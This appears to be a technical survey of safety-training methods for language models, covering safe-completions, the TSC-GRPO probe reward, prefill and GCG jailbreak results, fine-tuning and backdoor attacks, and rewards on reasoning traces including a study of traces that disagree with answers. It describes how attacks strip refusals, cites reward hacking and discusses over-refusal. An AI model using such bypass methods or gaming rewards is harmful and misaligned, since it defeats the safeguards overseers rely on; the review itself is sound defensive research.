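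Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four replies to each. In a controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, two released models that also differ in many ways besides safety training. The table shows the change from refusal training to safe-completions. Helpfulness scores range from 1 to 4 and cover only safe replies.

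| Comparison | Benign | Dual-use | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled, safety | Similar | Higher | Similar |
| Controlled, helpfulness | Slightly higher | Slightly higher | More than 1 point higher |
| GPT-5 against o3, safety | Higher | 9 percentage points higher | 10 percentage points higher |
| GPT-5 against o3, helpfulness | Higher | Higher | Higher |

The improvement in safety on dual-use prompts is the best evidence for the method, since it appeared in the controlled experiment and intent is hardest to judge on those prompts. The gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is partly due to how helpfulness is defined. A bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2, and the new reward explicitly encourages adding the advice.

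Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Replies with the worst safety rating were a third less common from the safe-completion model.

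The remaining failures also tended to be less serious. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. On malicious prompts about illegal activity, the controlled safe-completion model was slightly less safe than its refusal-trained counterpart, but Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor. One would expect minor failures from a reward that lets a little helpfulness make up for a small violation.

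Severity is hard to grade well. *OpenSafeIntent* classified replies to dual-use prompts by the kind of help given and found that general answers on the risky topic were often unsafe even without step-by-step instructions, because they could still reveal a weak point or a useful mechanism. Replies that turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help were unsafe much less often. Models were also less consistent about safety on explanations and troubleshooting than on requests for plans, where the danger is easier to see. A safety model that mainly checks for procedures would therefore reward some harmful explanations.

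The best model in that test, GPT-5.4, averaged only 0.56 out of 1 for help that was also safe, although this average includes malicious prompts, where a safe reply can often give little help. When models answered both the benign and dual-use versions of a task safely, they were only 0.04 less helpful on the dual-use one. Most of the loss on dual-use prompts came from unsafe answers rather than excessive caution.

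*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a reward model on guidelines of varying strictness so that it learns to separate borderline violations from severe ones. Developers can change the guidelines without collecting new human labels. Policies trained with the reward model stayed safe without over-refusing.

### Where intent still matters

Safe-completions still rely on classification. The safety model classifies replies, and each training prompt needs a category, such as privacy or illegal activity, to determine which policy applies. Intent also remains part of the policy. If a user writes "I want to blow up this building", the model should refuse to give even general information that it could otherwise provide.

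A simple calculation shows when intent should change the answer. Let $q$ be the probability that the user means harm, $H$ the harm the reply would then do, and $B$ its benefit to a well-meaning user. Answering is better than withholding the information if

$$(1-q)B > qH.$$

With $B = 1$ and $H = 1{,}000$, the model should withhold the answer even if 99% of the people asking are harmless. Detailed instructions for biological weapons are such a case, and estimating intent more precisely would rarely help. With $H = 10$, the model should answer unless $q$ is above about 9%, so evidence about the user can easily change the decision. The harm scale in Yuan and colleagues' evaluation similarly combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood, which depends partly on who is asking.

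Judging intent matters more when harm builds up over steps that each look harmless, as in the exploit requests that Trajectory Labs split into pieces for Fable 5.1. A reward of $h \cdot s$ on each reply separately would give every useful piece a nearly maximal score. Grading all the replies together would catch some of these cases, but perhaps not the four that ended in an exploit, since the critical steps came from another model. To stop those, a judge would have had to infer what the user was assembling, and a judge that acts on such inferences will also refuse some people who are defending a system.

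*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) provides some evidence that a reward can cover a whole sequence of actions. Agents had to complete tasks within stated limits on their actions, and a run lost some of its task reward if it broke those limits at any point. When permissions were restricted, agents trained with this penalty completed the task safely in 91.7% of attempts, compared with 72.9% before training and 25.0% after training on the task reward alone. In these tasks, a program could check whether an agent had crossed a limit. No such check exists for a user's purpose, so a reward based on intent would have to rely on a classifier's estimate from the whole conversation.

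## A probe that penalises harmful intent token by token

Ordinary refusal training gives a model little practice at stopping once it has begun a harmful reply. Two-Stage Causal-GRPO (TSC-GRPO), which Zhou and colleagues released in March 2026, is meant to teach this. It starts the model partway through harmful replies, runs a probe on every token the model adds, and lowers the reward for each token at which the probe still detects the original request's intent.

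### Safety in the first few tokens

Safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to a benchmark of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". These openings account for much of its safety. The pretrained version gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the same requests. When the researchers made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%, because text that begins like a refusal usually continues like one. The probabilities that the trained and pretrained models gave to each token of a harmful answer also differed a lot on the first few tokens and much less after that.

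The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is a product with one factor for each token:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_2 \mid x, h_1)\;\pi(h_3 \mid x, h_1, h_2)\cdots$$

Training can make this product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. A prefill supplies the first tokens, so that factor no longer protects the model. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful reply 42.1% of the time when prefilled with 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time with 40 tokens.

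Training concentrates on the opening partly because of how gradients are distributed across tokens. Under imitation, the gradient on a token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. Once a reply has begun "I cannot", even a pretrained model gives high probability to much of what follows, so the later tokens produce smaller updates. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) develop this argument in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Their proof assumes that $p$ gets close to 1, but in the Llama models they measured, it levelled off at around 0.5, so the later tokens should still contribute to training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens receive gradients from more of the loss because they influence every later prediction.

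Reinforcement learning has a similar gap. A policy that always opens with a refusal never samples the middle of a harmful answer, so the reward never penalises what the policy would do there.

To fix this, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 recovery examples, and half of the time placed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. Attack success with a 40-token prefill fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Against GCG, an attack without a prefill, it fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench. The protection weakens as the harmful text gets longer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that a version of Gemma-2-9B with this kind of training refused only 58.1% of AdvBench requests after a 500-token harmful prefill, compared with 0.4% for the original model. *ShallowDefend*, published in October 2026, still describes the safety alignment of current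 models as shallow.

### Whether the model loses track of the harm

Zhou and colleagues think that prefills work because they erase the model's internal representation of the request as harmful. They took 100 harmful queries from AdvBench and 100 safe ones from Alpaca, and fitted a linear probe to Llama-2-7B-Chat's final-layer hidden state at the end of each query. The probe was over 98% accurate. They then made every reply begin with "Sure, here is" and applied the same probe to the later tokens, where its accuracy fell to about 50%, or chance. They call this semantic representation decay.

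The drop in the probe's accuracy has other possible explanations. The researchers fitted the probe at one position and tested it at others, so its accuracy would also fall if the information were still there but lay in a different direction. The final layer's hidden state also mostly serves to predict the next token, and after "Sure, here" the next token is "is" whether the user asked about a bomb or a cake. Adding "Sure, here is" doesn't change the hidden states at the end of the query, and the model can still use them when it writes later tokens.

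Other experiments have found the signal after a harmful reply begins. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a harmfulness direction in Llama-3.1-8B both at the end of the prompt and during the reply. The PAIR attack suppressed the signal at the end of the prompt, but it returned strongly once the model was writing the harmful answer. With CodeAttack, it returned only weakly.

*Any-Depth Alignment* partly supports Zhou and colleagues. Harmful and benign replies were hard to tell apart at the most recently generated token, and increasingly so as the reply went on. But when the researchers inserted the formatting markers that normally open the model's turn, a linear probe on those markers was more than 99.5% accurate, in models from several families. The information was therefore still in the model, though it was hard to read from the latest token. This is a difficulty for TSC-GRPO,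 which computes its penalty from that token.

### Training the probe

The first stage of TSC-GRPO trains a probe that should give the same output for a request regardless of the text that follows it. The probe $g$ is a small neural network that maps a hidden state of the frozen model to a unit vector rather than a probability of harm.

Zhou and colleagues make several views of each query, meaning versions with different text added. A harmful query has four kinds:

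- the query alone;
- the query followed by a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is";
- the query followed by an adversarial suffix, a string that an attacker has optimised to defeat refusal;
- the query followed by the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, for every $k$ up to the answer's full length.

A safe query has two kinds, the query alone and the query followed by the first $k$ tokens of a helpful answer.

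The alignment loss pulls together the outputs for two views of the same query, whose hidden states are $h_i$ and $h_j$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(h_i) - g(h_j)\rVert^2.$$

A probe could reduce this loss to zero by sending every query to the same point. The uniformity loss prevents that by spreading different queries apart. For a batch of $B$ queries, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{un}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\Big(\min_{j\neq i}\lVert g(h_i)-g(h_j)\rVert\Big).$$

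A query adds 2.3 to the sum if its nearest neighbour is 0.1 away and nothing if that neighbour is 1 away. The probe minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{un}}$, where $\lambda$ weights the spreading term.

Neither loss uses a label for harm. The uniformity loss pushes a request for a bomb away from a request for a poison just as it pushes it away from a request for a cake. The probe therefore learns to distinguish individual queries, and nothing in its training groups harmful ones together. That may be enough for the second stage, which compares each token with one particular query, but the comparison then measures whether the reply is still about the request, not whether it is harmful.

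### What the theorem guarantees

Zhou and colleagues justify this probe with an identifiability theorem, a proof that training recovers a hidden quantity from the data. They write a hidden state as $h = f(c, s)$, where the content $c$ is what the user wants and the style $s$ is the surrounding text, such as "Sure" or "I cannot". They make two assumptions:

- Independence: the style reveals nothing about the content, so "Sure" is as likely to follow a harmful query as a safe one.
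- Connectivity: chains of paired views link every style to every other style.

The conclusion is that a probe that minimises both losses gives each intent its own point and ignores style completely. If the alignment loss is zero, paired views have the same output, and since chains of pairs connect all the styles of an intent, those styles all have the same output too. The uniformity loss is supposed to stop different intents from sharing a point.

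That last step works for a finite list of intents but can fail if intents vary continuously. If intents are spread evenly around a circle and the probe doubles every angle, its outputs are still spread evenly, but each pair of opposite intents lands on the same point. The uniformity loss cannot detect this problem because it only measures how evenly the outputs are spread.

The training data do not fully meet the independence assumption either. In the listed views, adversarial suffixes follow only harmful queries. An appendix adds safe queries followed by "Sure", which the method description omits, but these do not balance the suffixes.

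A more serious limitation is that the theorem treats whatever all the views of a query share as the query's content, and every view contains the query word for word. A probe that detected the exact wording would satisfy the theorem as well as one that detected the purpose, so the guarantee does not rule out the wording problems that affect ordinary probes. Paraphrases of each query would have been an obvious addition.

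The theorem is also hard to reconcile with the diagnosis that motivated it, which is that "Sure, here is" erases the intent. If it did, a probe could not recover the intent from the frozen model's hidden state.

### Starting from a harmful reply

The second stage trains the policy with GRPO. For safe queries, the policy generates replies as usual. For harmful queries, each group starts from a view with a compliant opening, an adversarial suffix or part of a harmful answer. The policy generates several continuations from that view, so the group should contain both harmful answers and refusals.

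Each token $t$ of a continuation gets a harm score

$$h_t = \max\big(0,\ \cos(g(s_t), z) - \tau\big),$$

where $s_t$ is the hidden state at that token, $z$ is the probe's vector for the original query and $\tau$ is a threshold. The reward for the whole continuation $y$ is

$$R(y) = R_{\text{general}}(y) - \alpha\sum_t h_t.$$

The general reward comes from Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that scores the quality of the reply. Without it, the policy could avoid every penalty by writing nothing.

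With $\tau = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, the values that worked best in the researchers' tests, and assuming a cosine of 0.7 for every harmful token, each harmful token has a score of 0.5 and receives a penalty of 0.45. The total penalty is 90 if the harmful reply continues for 200 tokens and 9 if it stops after 20.

GRPO's normalisation discards much of this detail. If half the group continues for 200 harmful tokens, the other half stops after 20 and the general rewards are equal, the advantages are −1 and +1, just as they would be for penalties of 90 and 89. The size of the gap matters only when a group contains more than two outcomes. With three replies that stop after 0, 20 and 200 harmful tokens, the advantages are +0.82, +0.59 and −1.41. Because the longest reply is penalised so much more than the others, refusing at once gets only a slightly higher advantage than refusing after 20 harmful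 tokens.

The probe scores every token, but the policy is trained only on the total. GRPO gives all the tokens in a reply the same advantage, so in this example the 20 harmful tokens before the late refusal also get +0.59, and the update makes them more probable. Giving each token only the penalties from its position onward would provide the finer feedback that Zhou and colleagues describe, but their advantage formula doesn't do this.

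### How the probe should react to a refusal

The reward works only if the probe's score falls when the policy refuses. But the first stage trains the probe to ignore style, and Zhou and colleagues state that the harm signal should persist whether the reply says "Sure" or "I cannot". If the probe did this perfectly, the cosine would be 1 at every token of every reply to a harmful query. With the settings above, each token would incur a penalty of 0.72, whether in a bomb recipe or a refusal. A 300-token refusal would be penalised by 216 and a 50-token recipe by 36, so the penalty would favour the recipe.

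In practice the probe probably falls short of this ideal, which may be why the method can work at all. Zhou and colleagues write that the probe learns to tell malicious compliance from safe refusal, but none of the listed views contains a refusal, so its score on refusals depends on how the network extrapolates from other text. Plotting the cosine over refusals and harmful continuations would show whether it falls when it should, but they do not report this.

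Even if the score falls, summing the penalty over tokens can favour short refusals. A considerate refusal that explains the danger and suggests a safer alternative stays somewhat on topic, so its cosine might be 0.3. At 150 tokens its penalty would be 13.5, while a bare 10-token refusal with the same cosine would have a penalty of 0.9. The general reward model would have to score the fuller refusal at least 12.6 points higher to make up the difference. Unlike potential-based shaping, this penalty can change which reply is best.

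Adding up scores has caused trouble for other rewards too. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that a policy trained on summed rewards for its reasoning steps learned to write only thinking steps, without solving the problem. The paper's remedy was to score a solution by its worst step instead of the total.

Something similar might work for refusal. One alternative is to average the penalty over tokens, which removes the direct advantage of short replies but could let a policy hide a brief harmful recipe in a long harmless text. Another is to use the highest score in the reply, which prevents this dilution but could let a single false alarm decide the reward.

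Several missing details also make the method hard to assess. Zhou and colleagues do not state whether the hidden states $s_t$ come from the policy or a frozen copy of the original model. With a frozen copy, the policy can lower the penalty only by changing what it writes, but the trainer has to run a second model on every rollout. If the states come from the policy, training might lower the penalty by changing them without changing the text. It is also unclear whether the penalty applies to safe queries, where it would discourage answers from staying on topic. The description omits the group size, the number of training steps, the size of the probe and the names of two of the six models it mentions.

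### Results against attacks

The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench in percent. In PSR, the model reflects on its own output. NemoGuard is a guard model.

| Model and defence | Prefill | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception | ReNeLLM | CodeChameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original | 27.10 | 47.84 | 51.02 | 24.17 | 8.42 | 31.35 | 80.16 |
| Llama-2-7B, TSC-GRPO | 0.00 | 18.62 | 15.56 | 12.46 | 6.47 | 18.17 | 25.51 |
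| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 51.24 | 73.86 | 72.88 | 28.57 | 86.60 | 80.48 | 96.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NemoGuard | 26.42 | 59.57 | 65.00 | 57.14 | 64.52 | 81.53 | 94.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PSR | 0.26 | 25.02 | 0.00 | 22.45 | 32.69 | 10.05 | 35.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TSC-GRPO | 0.00 | 17.94 | 0.00 | 17.28 | 24.49 | 4.63 | 24.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, imitation | 25.62 | 43.48 | 27.00 | 36.73 | 88.65 | 47.21 | 93.27 |
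| Qwen2.5-7B, PSR | 1.86 | 3.42 | 1.00 | 22.45 | 0.71 | 10.05 | 35.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TSC-GRPO | 0.00 | 1.35 | 0.00 | 16.45 | 0.00 | 2.58 | 26.32 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of prefill attacks fell from 51.24% to 0%, and that of GCG attacks fell from 73.86% to 17.94%. TSC-GRPO had the lowest or joint-lowest success rate against nearly every attack, although CodeChameleon still succeeded about a quarter of the time on all the models. TSC-GRPO improved much less on PSR than on imitation, and PSR had already almost eliminated the prefill attacks.

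The training covers compliant openings and adversarial suffixes, so the prefill and GCG results mostly test kinds of attack the policy was trained on. The lower rates for ReNeLLM, PAIR and DeepInception are better evidence that the training generalises. The researchers also train on partial harmful answers of every length, which could extend the protection further into a reply than Qi and colleagues' 100 tokens, but they do not report tests with long prefills.

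The baseline figures are less reliable than they appear. Zhou and colleagues ran the prefill comparisons themselves but copied the other baseline figures from earlier papers, whose test conditions may differ. For example, they list Llama-2-7B-Chat's GCG rate on AdvBench as 47.84%, while Qi and colleagues measured 65.6%. PSR's rates for three attacks are also identical to two decimal places on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Two different models are very unlikely to match this closely, so at least one row probably contains a copying error.

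These comparisons leave out the simplest alternative, Qi and colleagues' recovery training. Its GCG rate of 19.0% on Llama-2-7B-Chat is almost the same as TSC-GRPO's 18.62%. The test conditions may differ here as well, but these figures don't suggest that the probe adds much on this attack.

The ablations also do not show whether a probe works better than a judge that reads the text. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 made the model much more vulnerable to GCG, but this left only the general quality reward, so the result shows only that the policy needs some reward for safety. Training the probe without the views that contain adversarial suffixes and partial answers also weakened the defence. However, the second stage takes its starting points from the same views, and Zhou and colleagues do not state whether they kept those starting points in this ablation. They also found the best values of $\lambda$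 (0.8), $\alpha$ and $\tau$ by testing against GCG on AdvBench, so the main GCG results may be somewhat optimistic.

### Fine-tuning attacks and ordinary tasks

Someone with access to a model's weights can try to remove its refusals by training it further. Zhou and colleagues tested three such attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They compared TSC-GRPO with a constraint from Qi and colleagues that limits how much fine-tuning can change the probabilities of a reply's first tokens. The operator of a fine-tuning service could impose this constraint, but an attacker with the weights could ignore it. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after each attack.

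| Fine-tuning data | Original model | Original model with constraint | After TSC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests with harmful answers | 88.9 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Examples of an "absolutely obedient agent" | 79.5 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| Backdoor, tested with its trigger phrase | 90.9 | 10.9 | 6.5 |

These results are surprising because the reward does not train the model to withstand changes to its weights. Qi and colleagues' recovery-trained model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data, and Chua and colleagues could undo their defence with about 160 harmful examples. The test may also overlap with the training data. Zhou and colleagues follow Qi and colleagues' protocol, which tests on the HEx-PHI benchmark, but they also took their harmful training queries from HEx-PHI and do not mention holding any out. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of TSC-GRPO.

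The training did little damage to performance on ordinary tasks. Across the four models, scores on GSM8K, two coding benchmarks and TruthfulQA changed by between −1.6 and +3.7 percentage points. Accuracy on MBPP, one of the coding benchmarks, rose for every model, while TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.1 to 1.5 points for three of them.

None of these benchmarks measures over-refusal, since mathematics and coding questions rarely look dangerous. Chua and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RepBend, a defence that changes hidden states, and the model then refused every safe prompt in XSTest. Yet its GSM8K score fell only from 80.8% to 79.6%, and its score on HumanEval, a coding test, rose from 64.0% to 64.6%. TSC-GRPO's safe training queries come from Alpaca, a general instruction set, and Zhou and colleagues do not report adding benign queries with alarming words. Their model could therefore have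 become much more likely to refuse such queries without affecting the published utility scores.

### Recovery without a probe and other hidden-state rewards

A reward based on the final reply might be enough if starting the policy inside harmful text teaches it to recover. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. They trained reasoning models with DAPO, the variant of GRPO that discards unanimous groups. On half of the safety-related prompts, they started the model's reasoning with text from another model, using unsafe reasoning for harmful prompts and reasoning that leaned towards refusal for benign ones. The reward depended only on the final response, so the policy had to recover from the bad start to score well.

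When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had to continue from harmful reasoning, 45.05% of its responses to harmful requests were safe before training, 79.23% after plain DAPO and 98.70% after DAPO with the flawed starts. On XSTest, the helpfulness score fell from 90.40 to 78.00 with plain DAPO but was 91.87 with the flawed starts. Training a model to recover from flawed starts can therefore produce large gains without a probe, and including overcautious starts to responses to benign prompts may help limit over-refusal.

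Peng and colleagues also found that adding flawed reasoning to every harmful prompt made the model less safe than adding it to half of them, apparently because the model no longer learned to start reasoning safely on its own. TSC-GRPO never starts a harmful group from the plain query, so it may have the same weakness.

*Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* by Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) is the closest method to TSC-GRPO, since it also puts a hidden-state reward inside GRPO. It uses labelled examples of reasoning that is safe, unsafe or in need of reconsideration ("rethink"). Each label has a central vector $\mu$, and the reward for a piece of reasoning with vector $z$ is

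$$R_{\text{hidden}} = a\cos(z,\mu_{\text{safe}}) - b\cos(z,\mu_{\text{unsafe}}) + c\cos(z,\mu_{\text{rethink}}),$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are weights. Because $z$ comes from the last token of the reasoning, this reward does not add up over tokens and has no built-in preference for short text. The labels also give "unsafe" a definite meaning, which TSC-GRPO's probe lacks.

Luo and colleagues combine a reward based on a hidden-state estimate of safety with a judge's score for the final reply and a reward for agreement between the two. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a combined measure of harmful reasoning and harmful replies fell from 0.524 to 0.099 with all three rewards. It was 0.353 without the hidden-state reward, 0.279 without the judge's score and 0.371 without the agreement reward. These results are more direct evidence than any of the TSC-GRPO ablations that hidden states can add something to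 a text judge. Luo and colleagues added benign prompts because training on harmful ones alone caused over-refusal, but their main tests of usefulness cover only mathematics and coding.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) applies the same idea outside refusal, using probe readings as a reward for factually correct claims.

Hidden states can also guide training without reinforcement learning. HARC, a method from Chua and colleagues, fine-tunes a model so that the harmfulness and refusal directions are both active on harmful prompts and replies, and neither is active on harmless ones. It recomputes the directions every 200 steps because they move as the weights change. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate fell from 43.0% to 9.2%, and refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 10.9% to 3.5%.

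Preference training can also affect tokens later in a reply. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged curriculum suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard direct preference optimisation, and the resulting models were more robust to prefills.

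## Rewarding the reasoning that comes before the answer

A reasoning model can work out what a request is for in the reasoning trace it writes before its final answer. Most refusal rewards score only the answer, so a policy can plan a crime in its trace, refuse in its answer and still get the full reward. Two methods from 2026 also reward the trace. SARA rewards the policy for recognising a harmful request early, whereas SEAR rewards it for thinking through the harmful plan before refusing.

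### How reasoning affects refusal

A model without a reasoning trace has to refuse or comply within its first few tokens. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives an example where this would be hard. A user sends o1, an early reasoning model, a question in a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places, and tells it not to print the decoded text. In its trace, o1 decodes the question, which asks how to take payments for a porn site without the police tracing them. It then checks the request against OpenAI's policy, notes that the user is trying to trick it, and refuses.

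*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested whether the reasoning trace affects the decision to refuse. The study gave four open models 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, then sampled five traces per prompt and five answers per trace. If the models had decided before they began to reason, fixing the trace would have made no difference. In all four models, the answers varied much less once the trace was fixed.

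However, a trace can settle the outcome without much deliberation. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied prompts where different traces led to different outcomes. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often decided the outcome. On one request about identity theft, the average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1 when the trace began with the model trying to figure out how someone might do it, and 0 when the trace began by noting that someone was asking the model how to do it. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, settled on an outcome more gradually.

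### Rewards that depend only on the answer

Let $z$ be the trace, $y$ the answer and $r(y)$ a reward that depends only on the answer. The part of the expected update that changes the trace is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\bar r(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\big], \qquad \bar r(z) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z)}\big[r(y)\big].$$

The policy gets credit for a reasoning trace according to the answers that tend to follow it. Suppose the model recognises a bomb request at once in one trace and lists ingredients for 300 tokens in another, but refuses after both. The two traces earn the same reward, and if the model complied in other replies in the group, the update makes the list of ingredients more probable too.

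Deliberative alignment supervises the reasoning trace through imitation. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gives the model safety-related prompts with the relevant part of OpenAI's written policy, and the model writes traces that refer to the policy. A reward model with access to the policy filters the results. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the policy without seeing it. The same reward model then provides a score for reinforcement learning. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer benign prompts than GPT-4o, but those models differ in much more than their safety training.

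Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) published an open recipe called TARS in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. They started with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which does not normally write reasoning traces, and trained it on about 3,600 traces and answers that DeepSeek-R1 had written for 1,000 harmful prompts. They kept this stage light because heavier imitation made the model's replies less varied, which left fewer alternatives to select from during reinforcement learning.

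They then ran GRPO on 2,000 prompts, with between 10% and 90% of them harmful. Some of the harmful prompts came from attacking the model itself. The harmless ones combined ordinary instructions with prompts from OR-Bench, a set of benign requests that sound harmful. The reward was

$$R = f \cdot \begin{cases} r_s(y) & \text{if the prompt is harmful,}\\ \sigma(g(x,y)) & \text{if it is harmless,}\end{cases}$$

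where $f$ is 1 if the trace has the right format and 0 otherwise, and $g$ is a general reward model's score. The safety reward $r_s$ comes from a moderation classifier that scores the answer for several kinds of harm. If the highest score $m$ is below 0.1, $r_s$ is 1, and otherwise it is $1-m$.

Training on harmful prompts alone did not work. When asked how to make a Molotov cocktail, the policy could get the full reward by refusing, writing nothing, or saying something irrelevant, such as that cocktails are sweet. The reward quickly levelled off, the replies became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests. Adding harmless prompts, on which a stock refusal scores badly, made the reasoning longer again.

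TARS balanced safety and compliance better than reinforcement learning without reasoning traces, imitation or preference training. Reinforcement learning without traces also did better overall than imitation with traces, so the gain does not come from the traces alone. The model's reasoning averaged 290 tokens on requests for hate speech, which are easy to judge, and 457 on requests for advice that needs a qualified professional.

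Kim and colleagues also used GCG to attack the model, targeting the start of its reasoning trace. Sometimes the model wrote a harmful answer in the trace instead of reasoning, then gave a safe answer after it. The reward did not discourage this, because it never scored the content of the trace.

### Recovering from someone else's reasoning

RECAP, Peng and colleagues' method of training models on flawed starts to their reasoning, also rewards only the final answer. They developed it after finding that reasoning models tend to continue whatever reasoning they are given. The largest DeepSeek model they tested, with 32 billion parameters, gave safe answers to 72.2% of harmful requests when it reasoned on its own, but to only 35.1% when its reasoning began with 200 words from the smallest model. The smallest model improved from 14.0% to 51.1% when it began with reasoning from the largest.

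This training works only if the prefilled reasoning leads toward a wrong response. When the researchers prefilled safe reasoning instead, the model could earn the reward by continuing it, and it ended up less safe than a model trained without prefills. Lengthening the flawed prefills helped up to 500 words, but at 700 words both safety and helpfulness fell.

In one test of RECAP, an attacker replaced the entire reasoning trace, and the model had to answer immediately, with no chance to correct it. The 8-billion-parameter RECAP model still gave safe answers 98.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% after ordinary DAPO training. It must therefore have learned to answer safely despite the replaced trace. That protects the user, but it also means the answer can depart from the reasoning before it.

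### A measure of disagreement

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, treat such disagreement as a failure. They are a different group from the one behind TSC-GRPO. Their measure, the deceptive safety alignment rate (DSAR), is the share of replies to harmful prompts in which the trace and the answer disagree about safety:

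$$\text{DSAR} = \Pr\big[r(z) \neq s(y)\big].$$

Here $s(y)$ is 1 if a guard model judges the answer safe. The trace's score $r(z)$ is 1 if the guard judges the whole trace safe, or if an LLM judge finds a sentence that recognises the harm and gives it as a reason to refuse, stop or redirect. A sentence that calls the request illegal but continues to help does not count.

The researchers tested five models on 313 StrongREJECT prompts, with and without a prefill that began a harmful plan in the trace. Each cell shows the percentage without the prefill, then with it.

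| Model | Traces with a sentence recognising harm | Safe answers | DSAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-8B | 89.1 → 52.1 | 99.4 → 97.4 | 5.75 → 37.38 |
| DS-LLaMA3-8B | 49.8 → 39.3 | 53.0 → 50.2 | 23.64 → 28.75 |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | 90.7 → 53.4 | 99.4 → 87.9 | 2.56 → 33.23 |
| DS-Qwen2-14B | 65.8 → 32.9 | 61.0 → 53.7 | 26.20 → 25.56 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0 → 97.8 | 100 → 98.7 | 0.00 → 1.60 |

In DS-Qwen3-8B, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, the prefill made disagreement 13 times as common. The prefill affected the traces much more than the answers. An evaluator who didn't look at the traces would have seen little wrong with Gemma under attack.

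DSAR measures mismatch between a model's trace and its answer, not safety. A model that plans a crime in its trace and then explains it in its answer has a DSAR of zero. That is why the rate for DS-Qwen2-14B could fall slightly under attack while both its traces and its answers became less safe. DSAR also counts a safe answer after unsafe reasoning the same as an unsafe answer after safe reasoning, although only the second gives the user a harmful answer. "Deceptive" is also a strong word for a mismatch that an attacker created by writing the start of the trace.

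The automated pipeline matched the majority label 92% of the time on 100 replies that three people had labelled. It counted only 18 of those replies as showing a disagreement, so its accuracy on disagreements is uncertain.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the problem to rewarding only the answer. As evidence, they show that hidden states for harmful and benign prompts are further apart at the start of the answer than at the start of the trace. But GPT-OSS-20B has the same gap, and its traces and answers almost never disagree, so the gap alone cannot explain the problem.

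### SARA: rewarding early recognition

To reduce this disagreement, SARA (Safety-Aware Reasoning Alignment) scores the trace and the answer separately on harmful prompts. A guard model gives each a safety score between 0 and 1, $R_{\text{cot}}$ for the trace and $R_{\text{ans}}$ for the answer. The LLM judge then looks for the first sentence that recognises the harm and turns away from it. If the trace has $N$ sentences, numbered from 0, and that sentence is number $k^*$, the recognition score is

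$$R_{\text{SA}} = 1 - \frac{k^*}{N},$$

or 0 if there is no such sentence. The reward is

$$R_{\text{harm}} = \tfrac12 R_{\text{cot}} R_{\text{SA}} + \tfrac12 R_{\text{ans}}.$$

Some invented scores show how the parts combine:

| Reply to a harmful prompt | $R_{\text{cot}}$ | $R_{\text{SA}}$ | $R_{\text{ans}}$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the harm at once, then refuses | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
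| Recognises it halfway through, then refuses | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Never recognises it, but refuses | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
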